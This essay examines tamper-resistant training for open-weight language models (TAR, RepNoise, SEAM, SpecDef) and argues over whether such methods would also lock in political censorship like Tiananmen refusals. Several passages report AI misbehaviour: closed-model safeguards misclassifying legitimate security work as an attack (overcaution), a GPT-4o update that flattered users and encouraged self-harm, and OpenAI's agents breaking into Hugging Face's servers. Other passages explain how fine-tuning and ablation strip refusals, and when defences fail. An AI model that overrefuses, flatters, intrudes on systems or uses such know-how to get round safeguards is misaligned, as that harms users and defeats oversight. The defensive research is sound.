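# Tamper-Resistant AI Safeguards and Censorship

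## Refusals, open weights and tampering

Large language models are programs that learn to write text from very large collections of it, and nearly every company that builds one trains it to refuse some requests. For example, one developer has trained its model to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe (nerve agents are chemical weapons that attack the nervous system). Another has trained its model to refuse questions about what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. Both companies then publish their models for anyone to download, and a person who downloads either one can usually undo the refusal without much trouble.

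Researchers are working on training methods that would make refusals to help with weapons survive attempts to remove them. But the developer chooses which subjects or requests the protected refusals cover, and a developer who answers to a government censor could include Tiananmen Square. It is unclear whether anyone can make refusals about weapons hard to remove without also giving censors a way to make refusals about Tiananmen Square just as hard to remove.

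*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compares R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with models from American companies. It defines global censorship as a refusal that all the major models share, such as their refusal to give instructions for making weapons. Local censorship is a refusal or distortion that one model shows and the comparison models lack, such as R1's refusal to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

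These labels reflect how far developers agree, not how much harm an answer could do. If every company adopted the censor's rule, refusals to answer questions about Tiananmen would count as global censorship too. Purpose is a better basis for classifying refusals. A safety refusal aims to prevent serious harm to people, while a political refusal keeps political facts or opinions from the user, whether by declining or by evading the question. Many requests are hard to classify this way, but the nerve agent and Tiananmen examples are clear.

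### How a developer trains a refusal

The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, until it predicts the next word or fragment of a word well. By then the model has learned both chemistry and history. People then write sample requests with the replies they want, some of which are refusals, and the developer adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. Human raters then compare replies that the model has produced, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the sort of reply the raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

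Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes these later stages as changing the probabilities of different replies. After training, a request for a nerve-agent recipe makes an apology very likely and a recipe very unlikely. Nothing in the procedure is specific to chemistry, so the same steps with sample requests about the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989 produce the refusal a censor wants.

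*The Open-Weight Problem*, The Counterfactual's explainer for people who work on policy, describes refusal training as a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that stays in the weights. Lin lists a similar description as a misconception. Refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it doesn't leave an untouched core, and changing the refusals can have effects elsewhere in the model. The correction is fair, but it concerns where refusals sit, and only experiments can show how easily someone can undo them. On either account, the knowledge may well survive refusal training.

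Removing a refusal can only expose information the model has learned, though. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of internet censorship have left information about protests largely missing from Chinese online text. A model that learned mostly from such text might have little to tell about 4 June even with its refusal gone. A developer can also create such a gap on purpose, by filtering the training data or by later training. This knowledge removal works differently from a refusal.

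### What changes when the weights are public

With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on the company's machines and users access the model over the internet. The company can monitor for misuse, add filters and block customers, and outsiders cannot change the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that this oversight helped Anthropic learn that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and change it, but the developer cannot monitor what people ask it in the same way.

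Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, because copies stay wherever people have saved them.

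A safeguard is anything built into a model to stop it from giving certain outputs, and trained refusals are the most common example. Tampering means changing the model's weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) so that a safeguard stops working. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a safeguard without removing it. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, whereas tampering generally requires access to the model's internals.

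One common form of tampering is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People also fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as making a model better at contract law, and Casper and colleagues cite findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards as a side effect. Removing safeguards deliberately takes very little fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which refusals broke down after a handful of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

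Ablation suppresses the internal signal associated with refusal, so the model answers requests it used to decline. It requires no retraining. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ablated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The count shows how easy ablation has become, but not who downloads the models or why.

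Some of those people are dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A criminal who wants a nerve agent can likewise remove a text model's refusals and ask again how to make one. What he gets depends on how much accurate chemistry the model can produce.

A historian can do the same with the refusal about 4 June, and so can a company that wants an assistant without a censor's rules. The Israeli firm Hirundo says it has done this for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Access to the weights makes it possible for anyone to remove both political and weapons refusals, though whether the two take exactly the same effort is an open question.

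Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, also concludes that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too. The experiment he reported supports only the claim about censorship. The company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model and found that the political censorship did not carry over, but it did not test requests that would trigger general safety rules. The fine-tuning results are better evidence that other guardrails are easy to remove.

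Defenders also benefit from this freedom. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. The CBS News article on open-weight models that describes this episode also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks". They also have a commercial interest in the policy, but the Hugging Face case is a concrete example of safety refusals hindering security work.

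### Rules in the weights and filters on the server

Some refusals come from filters rather than from a model's weights. A company that runs a model as an online service usually adds these separate programs to read the user's request or the model's reply and block whatever breaks a rule. Lin reports that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 protests or the status of Taiwan. R1 also has political refusals trained into its weights, and these remain when someone downloads the model and runs it at home without the filters. Naseh and colleagues found such refusals when they examined R1 outside DeepSeek's service.

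Casper and colleagues think that publishing a filter together with a model's weights can be very valuable, but they also call such a filter trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A filter therefore gives no protection against a criminal who has the weights, and a censor cannot rely on one beyond the servers he controls. Tamper-resistant training tries to defend the rules in the weights, which are the only rules that stay with the model wherever it runs.

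It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort refusals by their form. They attribute error messages and stock phrases that recur word for word to filters, and refusals in varied wording to training. This is a reasonable first guess, but Naseh and colleagues got template-like answers from R1 without any of DeepSeek's filters in place, so a stock phrase does not prove that it came from a filter. A more reliable test is to run the weights alone and see which refusals remain.

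There is some evidence on both layers for Qwen. Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B, and another language model classified 98 of the answers as censored. These figures come from Interpretic itself, a company that also publishes a modified version of the model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November. The same article cites SpeechMap, a public research project that got many errors in 2025 from Qwen-Max, a model Alibaba offers as a commercial service. SpeechMap attributed the errors to an additional layer of censorship on Alibaba's side, which is plausible, though the cause of an error is seldom clear from the error message.

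### Hard and soft censorship

A model can also withhold information from a reader while appearing to answer. Noels and colleagues use "hard censorship" for an open refusal or an off-topic placeholder, and "soft censorship" for an answer that leaves out or plays down important elements. Falsified facts belong under soft censorship too, since a false account leaves a reader at least as badly off as a partial one.

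According to the CBS News report on Qwen, the model often refuses questions about 4 June 1989 and reminds the user to comply with the relevant laws and regulations. Jonathan Hall, who reviews legislation on state threats for the British government, pressed Qwen 3 on the same events and got the answer that no military deployment had taken place at Tiananmen Square that day. Rediff News' *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'* relays his account from the Daily Telegraph.

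False answers are hard to interpret as evidence of censorship, because models make mistakes for many reasons. Noels and colleagues exclude wrong answers because they think a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up, but Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship. One of their examples is a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That answer could as easily result from ignorance as from policy, and the models from outside China in their study were also completely wrong in 6 to 10 per cent of their answers. Hall's example is stronger evidence, because Qwen 3 cited Chinese government records for its denial.

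Soft censorship may now be the more common form. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested current models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek's latest model refuses often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Ablation does not help when a model answers the question about 4 June with the official account, because there is no refusal to suppress. Someone would have to notice that the answer was wrong and then retrain the model on that subject.

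### Lock-in as a matter of cost

Lock-in is a state in which changing a rule takes more resources than the people who live under it have. It comes in degrees and differs from person to person, so it is useful to ask who would need to contribute how much to change the rule. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that defenders can only hope to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much effort, data and computing a safeguard withstands before it fails while the model stays useful. The definition has to include usefulness because, as Tamirisa and colleagues remark, a developer could otherwise get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model useless.

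There is a ceiling on the cost. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large share of the computing that went into the original training, because with that much he could train a model of his own without the safeguard. Most people have a cheaper way out, which is to use another developer's model. Let *T* be the cost of removing a rule from a given model, *A* the cost of getting an equally good model without the rule, and *B* what a person can afford. The rule is locked in for that person when

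min(*T*, *A*) > *B*.

Tamper-resistant training raises *T* and leaves *A* unchanged. For the nerve-agent recipe, *A* stays low as long as some other model of similar ability has a refusal that is easy to remove. For the question about 4 June, *A* is close to zero in most countries, where a reader can ask a different chatbot. It is higher in China, where the government began to block ChatGPT in February 2023 (Pan and Xu).

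*B* varies just as much. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's guardrails once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes an internet connection and a laptop worth about $400. A company can spend far more than that. Somebody who uses a censored model only through its maker's app cannot change the weights, however much they spend, and would have to switch to another copy or service.

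A rule also has to be removed only once. Whoever pays to remove it can publish the altered model, and everybody after that pays only for a download and a machine to run it on. So if the same training defended both refusals, removing them could be too expensive for a lone reader as well as for a lone poisoner. The reader would have to hope that somebody richer removes the rule and gives the result away, which is what the defence is meant to prevent with the nerve-agent refusal.

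## How tamper-resistant training works and where the rules enter

A developer who wants to raise *T*, the effort needed to remove a rule from an open-weight model, has to do so before publishing the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for defences against tampering, groups these defences by the stage at which they apply. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can constrain the fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. A developer who has published the weights can do neither, because attackers fine-tune the model on their own machines. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the goal is to make the effort of removing a rule closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning.

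Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024, and later researchers have regularly compared their defences with it. During TAR training, the developer repeatedly simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less.

### The attacker that TAR prepares for

The developer builds a safeguard *G* into a model with weights θ and publishes the resulting weights, θ_G. The safety metric measures how well the model withholds whatever the developer wants withheld, and the capabilities metric measures how useful it is otherwise. An attacker can change θ_G in any way, but his compute is limited to roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. He tries to make the safety metric as low as possible, and the defence succeeds if the metric stays high after a broad range of strong attacks.

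Tamirisa and colleagues tried TAR on two kinds of safeguard. One was knowledge removal, which they tested with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous material but exclude the dangerous material itself. They measured safety as the share of questions the model answered incorrectly.

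The other safeguard was refusal. Its safety metric is the share of attempts that fail to get a harmful answer in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

All the attacks in these experiments used fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test TAR against ablation and did not design it to stop jailbreaks.

### An ordinary safeguard, then simulated attacks

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For refusals, this can be the preference training that most developers already do. For knowledge removal, Tamirisa and colleagues used a technique they call random mapping. At each layer, a model's activations represent every word or word fragment as a list of numbers. Random mapping assigns each word or fragment a fixed random list and trains the model to produce that list whenever the text comes from the forbidden collection. The model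 also continues to train on ordinary text so that it doesn't forget everything else.

Random mapping alone lowered the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 27.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6 per cent on average. The second stage of TAR is meant to prevent this recovery.

The second stage has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current weights on forbidden text for 64 steps. For biosecurity, there were six simulated attacks, which used different texts and learning rates (the learning rate sets how large each step is). The developer then measures how much of the safeguard remains after the attack, using forbidden examples that were not used in the attack.

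In the outer loop, the developer returns to the pre-attack weights and changes them slightly, in a direction that would have left the attacked version safer. A second adjustment preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The developer then attacks the new weights. The biosecurity model went through 750 outer steps.

It would be very expensive to work out exactly how a change in the original weights affects the outcome of a 64-step attack, because the calculation would have to run back through every step for billions of weights. TAR takes a shortcut. It writes the attacked weights as

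attack(θ) = θ + δ,

where δ is the total change that the attack made, and treats δ as a constant. Whatever adjustment would improve the attacked weights then goes directly onto the original ones. This is only an approximation, since different starting weights would have led to a different δ, and the case for using it rests on the experimental results.

A second shortcut saves more computing. A 64-step attack includes every shorter attack, so the developer can take measurements along the way, for instance at every fourth step, and treat each of those points as the end of a separate attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the models trained against longer attacks resisted tampering for longer in a 1,000-step test.

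### The objective

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the ones its trainer wants, and training lowers it in small steps. TAR looks for the weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E_(attack ∼ A_train) [ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half concerns the forbidden material. A_train is the set of simulated attacks, and attack(θ) is the model's weights after one of them. D_TR contains examples of what the developer wants to defend. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still handles those examples as the developer intended. E is the average over attacks drawn from A_train.

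The second half uses D_retain, a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain, a loss that rises when the model gets worse at handling that text. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each half counts. For biosecurity, they were 4 and 1.

L_retain has two parts of its own, averaged over the texts *x* in D_retain:

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ_G0(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word. h_θ(x) is the model's internal representations of *x* under the current weights, and h_θ_G0(x) is its representations of *x* after the first stage. Penalizing the squared distance between them keeps the model's representations of ordinary text close to what they were before the simulated attacks began.

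The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Fine-tuning on forbidden text lowers the model's loss on that text, so Tamirisa and colleagues tried training the model to keep that loss high during an attack. The loss jumped during the attacker's first few steps, then fell as usual.

They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions across the fragments in its vocabulary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they used, has 128,256 fragments, so its entropy peaks at ln(128,256), or about 11.76, when every fragment is equally likely to come next. A model near that value on a biology text is guessing almost at random. In one test of the finished model, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, although the simulated attacks in training had lasted only 64.

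The refusal version of TAR uses a different loss, direct preference optimisation, because blind guessing would be a poor way to refuse a request. This loss compares two replies to the same prompt and falls as the model favours the preferred one more strongly. In TAR the preferred reply is a refusal and the other is harmful. The developer computes the loss after the simulated attack, which trains the model to still prefer refusing after somebody has fine-tuned it to comply.

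### Where the rules enter

The weights, the simulated fine-tuning, the shortcut with δ and the two multipliers have the same form whether the safeguard covers biology or any other subject. The developer sets the subject through the data, which consists of the examples behind the first-stage safeguard, the forbidden text that the simulated attackers train on, the examples in D_TR, and the ordinary text in D_retain, which shows the model what to leave unchanged. L_TR specifies what the model should do with the forbidden examples, such as guess blindly or refuse.

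The safety metric shapes the training even though it isn't part of the objective. The developer picks D_TR and L_TR because he expects that lowering the loss will raise the metric, then uses the metric to judge whether the training has worked. If he chose a metric that counted correct answers about 4 June as failures, he would tune the rest of the training to prevent those answers.

The protected list, meaning the subjects or requests that a developer chooses to defend against tampering, is therefore defined mostly by datasets. For part of the biosecurity data, Tamirisa and colleagues had another language model sort passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, by whether they concerned cellular biology. The 7,558 passages that did were treated as forbidden, and the other 42,426 as permitted. Students learn cellular biology from textbooks, so this part of the list covers far more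 than biological weapons. The chemistry dataset is private, so outsiders cannot inspect it. For cybersecurity, the researchers collected about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions. The refusal version used a public set of conversations from Anthropic, with refusals as the preferred replies.

The result depends closely on what these files contain, as one mistake showed. After releasing their first models, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a dataset in D_retain contained significant forbidden material. They had been training the model to keep some of the knowledge they were also training it to lose, and the models were vulnerable to certain prompts. When they cleaned the dataset and trained new models with the same method and settings, the vulnerability disappeared.

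*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of TAR, proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would take an attacker more resources than starting from scratch. The researchers used an algorithm they called "meta-learned adversarial censoring" to block BERT, a small language model of an older type, from learning to identify a person's gender, a task unrelated to weapons. The model could still learn to classify people's professions. One danger they wanted to guard against was an oppressive government adapting a public model to identify dissidents.

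So researchers have already run closely related procedures with quite different lists, though the quality of protection may vary from list to list. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the forerunner to Llama-3-8B, it protected the three weapons subjects unevenly and damaged general ability more than TAR did.

### What TAR achieved on Llama-3-8B

Llama-3-8B is an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Its eight billion weights make it small by 2026 standards. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity version in 26 ways and the other two versions in 24, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. Accuracy after attack is the average over all these attacks. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, excluding the subjects related to the forbidden one.

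| Forbidden subject | Accuracy on it, undefended | Accuracy on it, TAR after attack | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The average attacker recovered almost none of the chemistry knowledge and some of the biology. Four other methods of removing knowledge did far worse on biosecurity, where attacks brought accuracy back to between 61.3 and 66.0 per cent. In an October 2024 talk presenting the work of Tamirisa and colleagues, Mantas Mazeika called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models.

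However, the biosecurity model lost 12.6 percentage points of general accuracy, a large loss for anyone who wants to use it for something else. The developer can adjust the balance between protection and general ability through λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1, general accuracy was 62.5 per cent and biosecurity accuracy after attack was 39.9 per cent. Raising it to 4 strengthened the protection, lowering biosecurity accuracy after attack by 4.7 points, but also lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points.

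Legitimate users can still fine-tune the model, within limits. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity version on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its biosecurity score barely changed. But when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model was also bad at everything else. Somebody who fine-tunes on data that happens to contain forbidden material could therefore end up with a poor model without knowing why.

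The protection also depended heavily on which attacks the developer had simulated. One attack that combined ordinary and forbidden text broke early versions of TAR and brought biosecurity accuracy up to 58.7 per cent. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7 per cent. As they argue, this is evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. But a patch comes too late for a model that has already been published, so the developer has to anticipate the attack before release.

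The refusal result is much weaker than the biosecurity result. After attack, the TAR model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model, according to the paper's results table. (The paper's text gives 61.7 per cent for TAR.) On the table's figures, TAR cut harmful compliance by 8.6 points, or about an eighth. On biosecurity, it removed 35.3 of the 45.5 points that separated the undefended model from chance, or more than three quarters.

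The TAR model also refused less often before anyone had tampered with it, complying with 31.4 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 14.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Its score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues say that compliance before attack was not their priority. The training did provide some resistance, since the attacks raised the TAR model's compliance by 32.5 points and the ordinary model's by 57.8. But a developer who published the TAR model would be giving criminals who cannot tamper with it a more compliant assistant.

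Refusals may be harder to defend than gaps in knowledge, because a model that refuses still has the information in its weights. The experiments don't settle this, since the refusal version was trained for 100 outer steps instead of 750, with a λ_TR of 0.1 instead of 4. Longer or stronger training might have done better. A refusal to discuss 4 June has more in common with the refusal experiment than with the biosecurity one, so the biosecurity figures are a poor guide to how well TAR would protect it.

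### Disrupting internal representations

Some defences work directly on the model's internal representations of harmful text. Representation rerouting, which Tamirisa and colleagues used as a comparison, trains the model until its representations of harmful requests point in a direction unrelated to the original ones. The resulting model complied with only 1.4 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning attacks but 84.8 per cent after them, a higher rate than for the ordinary Llama model.

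A related method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the information in those representations. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed it because safety training tends to leave harmful abilities in place. Their method minimises

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The first term is the model's loss on harmless examples, which should stay low. The second measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The third is the model's loss on harmful answers, which training pushes up because the term has a minus sign. The multipliers α and β weight the second and third terms.

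The harmful dataset determines what content is forbidden. The paper defines a successful attack in terms of behaviour "designated harmful by the defender", which leaves the choice entirely to whoever runs the training. In the experiments, the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers in 14 categories, including animal abuse and violent crime. The method needs a safe answer for each unsafe one, which makes the data more expensive to collect.

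On a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, an attack with 10,000 harmful examples raised the average harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.74 without the defence and to 0.12 with it. The defence also protected against categories of harm missing from its training data. When Rosati and colleagues left out a whole category, such as crime or privacy, and then attacked with examples from it, the harmfulness score stayed at 0.14 or below.

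An attack using harmful questions from a different dataset broke RepNoise's defence. Depending on how closely the attacker's data resembles the developer's, RepNoise can therefore cover a category that nobody listed as harmful and miss a request that clearly belongs to a listed one. Its inventors acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data could also defeat it.

### Models that lose their abilities when someone retrains them

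A developer can also try to make the attack ruin the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals is left with a useless model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe a version of this called SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*.

It uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss changes the harmless loss *L*_b to approximately

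*L*_b(θ − η *g*_a) ≈ *L*_b(θ) − η (*g*_a · *g*_b).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product *g*_a · *g*_b is negative and the harmless loss goes up, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains for this by adding the cosine similarity of the two gradients to the loss. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, so lowering it pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

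The full loss is

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd,

where L_sd is the cosine similarity. L_ul is the loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed, so that training makes harmful answers less likely and the attacker needs more steps to restore them. L_up is the loss on refusals to the same prompts, and lowering it teaches the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

The developer specifies the forbidden content in the set of harmful examples, which is used to compute *g*_a and L_ul and provides the prompts for L_up. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 4,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The harmless set determines which abilities the attacker will lose, so it has a role here that it doesn't have in training a plain refusal.

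In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that weak attacks left the model's harmfulness low, while strong attacks made its general performance collapse. The approximation above holds only for small steps, so experiments are needed to show what happens over a long attack. But an attacker can try many more settings than a paper reports.

### Slowing the attacker's learning

The last family of methods doesn't need a list. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SpecDef that makes any further training of a model slow or unstable.

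SpecDef relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots and training fails, so the attacker has to use a smaller learning rate and take more steps. SpecDef raises the curvature by multiplying some of the numbers that determine how strongly a few layers stretch their input. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output, so the model gives practically the same answers as before and scores about the same on standard tests. For a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI, this takes under 15 seconds.

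Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama model from which an earlier method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back above 60 per cent within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 10,000, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning defeated all the earlier defences, including TAR, though a model whose developers had filtered its training data resisted fine-tuning for longer than TAR did.

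SpecDef makes the whole model hard to change, including the safeguard it already has. That safeguard alone determines what is forbidden, because the developer specifies no rule in SpecDef itself. This is a serious drawback for an open-weight model, since a law firm that wanted to fine-tune it on contracts would run into the same obstacle as a criminal with chemistry texts.

An attacker who understands the method can provably restore fast training by making the model larger, and the extra size needed grows only in proportion to the model's original size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by controlling the speed of training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore distinguish preventing accidental damage to safeguards, where SpecDef can help, from stopping a skilled and determined attacker.

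### A toy calculation

A calculation with a single adjustable weight shows the basic effect of slowed learning. It greatly simplifies the methods in that family, and it does not represent TAR because it includes no simulated attacks.

Suppose that a model's willingness to answer some kind of request depends on a compliance score *z*, and that it complies with probability

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

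Let the score be *z* = *s* · *u*. The developer fixes *s* before publishing the model, and the attacker can change *u*. The score starts at −4, where the model complies just under 2 per cent of the time. The attacker wants to raise it to 0, where the model complies half the time.

He raises log σ(*z*) by gradient steps on *u* with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of log σ(*s* · *u*) with respect to *u* is *s* · (1 − σ(*z*)), so each step adds 0.1 · *s* · (1 − σ(*z*)) to *u*. Since *z* is *s* times *u*, the same step changes *z* by

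Δ*z* = 0.1 · *s*² · (1 − σ(*z*)).

A small *s* slows the attacker twice. It makes each change in *u* smaller, and it also makes any given change in *u* count for less in *z*. Treating the steps as continuous and adding them up from *z* = −4 to *z* = 0 gives

number of steps ≈ (10 / *s*²) · (5 − e^(−4)) ≈ 49.8 / *s*².

The attacker needs about 50 steps with *s* = 1 and about 4,980 with *s* = 0.1. A user could not tell the two models apart on the day of release, because both start at *z* = −4 and refuse equally often. The only difference is that *u* starts at −4 in the first and −40 in the second.

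In this toy version, the attacker can multiply his learning rate by 100 and finish in 50 steps again. SpecDef is designed to block this, since the high curvature makes large steps fail. A closer imitation of SpecDef would keep *s* at 1 and force the attacker to use a learning rate of 0.001, which also takes about 4,980 steps.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the requests are about. If *z* is the score for nerve-agent recipes, the attacker needs about 4,980 steps, and if it is the score for questions about 4 June 1989, the historian needs the same number. This assumes that both refusals start at the same score and that the same *s* governs both. In a real model, one refusal could be more deeply trained than the other, or the two could depend on different weights.

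## The argument that the same training would entrench censorship

The toy calculation gives the historian and the poisoner the same number of steps because it includes nothing about what either of them wants to know. If real tamper-resistant training is similar in this respect, every improvement in it could also help a censor. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The training works with any protected list.
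2. The strength of the protection does not depend on whether the list deserves protection.
3. Some developers or governments want political rules that last.
4. Those developers or governments can obtain the method.
5. Therefore, progress in making refusals robust also strengthens censorship.

Henderson and colleagues, who designed one of these methods, assume that somebody has already defined the harmful use, and write that "it is up to the model creator to determine those values". They also acknowledge that such judgements can encode biases.

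In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), several of the inventors of RepNoise turn the developer's choice into part of a formal definition. A defended model resists an attack if

f(M_t, D_harmful) ≤ φ,

where M_t is the model after *t* steps of the attacker's training, D_harmful is a set of harmful examples, f measures how harmful the model's outputs are, and φ is the most harm the developer will accept. Under strong resistance, the inequality holds however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, it holds until he has used up his budget. The developer chooses φ and the measure f, which could be an automatic classifier of toxic language or, for a censor, of accurate accounts of 4 June 1989.

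The researchers admit that defining harm is contentious and could favour some groups at the expense of others. They also describe their work as one case of domain authorization, a broader programme for controlling which subjects a model can be used for. They suggest extending their framework to health, law, finance and military applications, which are high-risk but not explicitly harmful.

### Same method, same durability, equal importance

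People who say that the same training would entrench censorship may mean that a censor could use the same method, that the censor's rules would last as long as a ban on weapons recipes, or that the two uses matter equally. These claims need different premises.

The claim about the method assumes only that the training works with any list. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test TAR on political questions, but there is no obvious reason the training could not run on a file of questions about 4 June.

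The second premise is not enough to show that censorship would be as durable as a safeguard. The training has no access to a list's moral merit, so merit cannot directly affect the result, but lists can differ in other ways that do affect it. TAR protected the removal of biosecurity knowledge far better than it protected refusals (with different settings for each), so using the same method does not guarantee the same durability.

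Removing a safeguard and removing censorship can differ in how much the attacker has to teach the model. Research by the British government's AI Security Institute and two partners found that removing harmful data before training can resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Durability therefore depends partly on what the model has learned. If a model has never learned the relevant chemistry, the poisoner has to supply a lot of technical text. A historian could probably repair a gap about 4 June with far less, because the main facts fit into an encyclopaedia article.

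Partial success is also more useful to the historian than to someone trying to make a nerve agent. A roughly correct account of the killings gives the historian most of what he wanted, and he can check it against a book. A recipe for a nerve agent may be useless if it is only roughly correct, and testing it is dangerous. Even if 500 steps of fine-tuning weakened both safeguards by the same proportion, the political one could fail in practice while the other still worked.

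Other differences favour the censor. A company that sells a general assistant cannot let its chemistry safeguards spoil ordinary chemistry answers, but a censor may not mind if the model also refuses harmless questions about Beijing in the 1980s, so he can ban topics broadly. To show that both kinds of refusal are equally durable, researchers would have to apply tamper-resistant training to both on the same model, with the same settings, and attack them equally hard.

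The claim that the two uses matter equally is a value judgement, and none of the four premises contains it. Someone can accept all four and still think preventing a chemical attack is worth some extra censorship.

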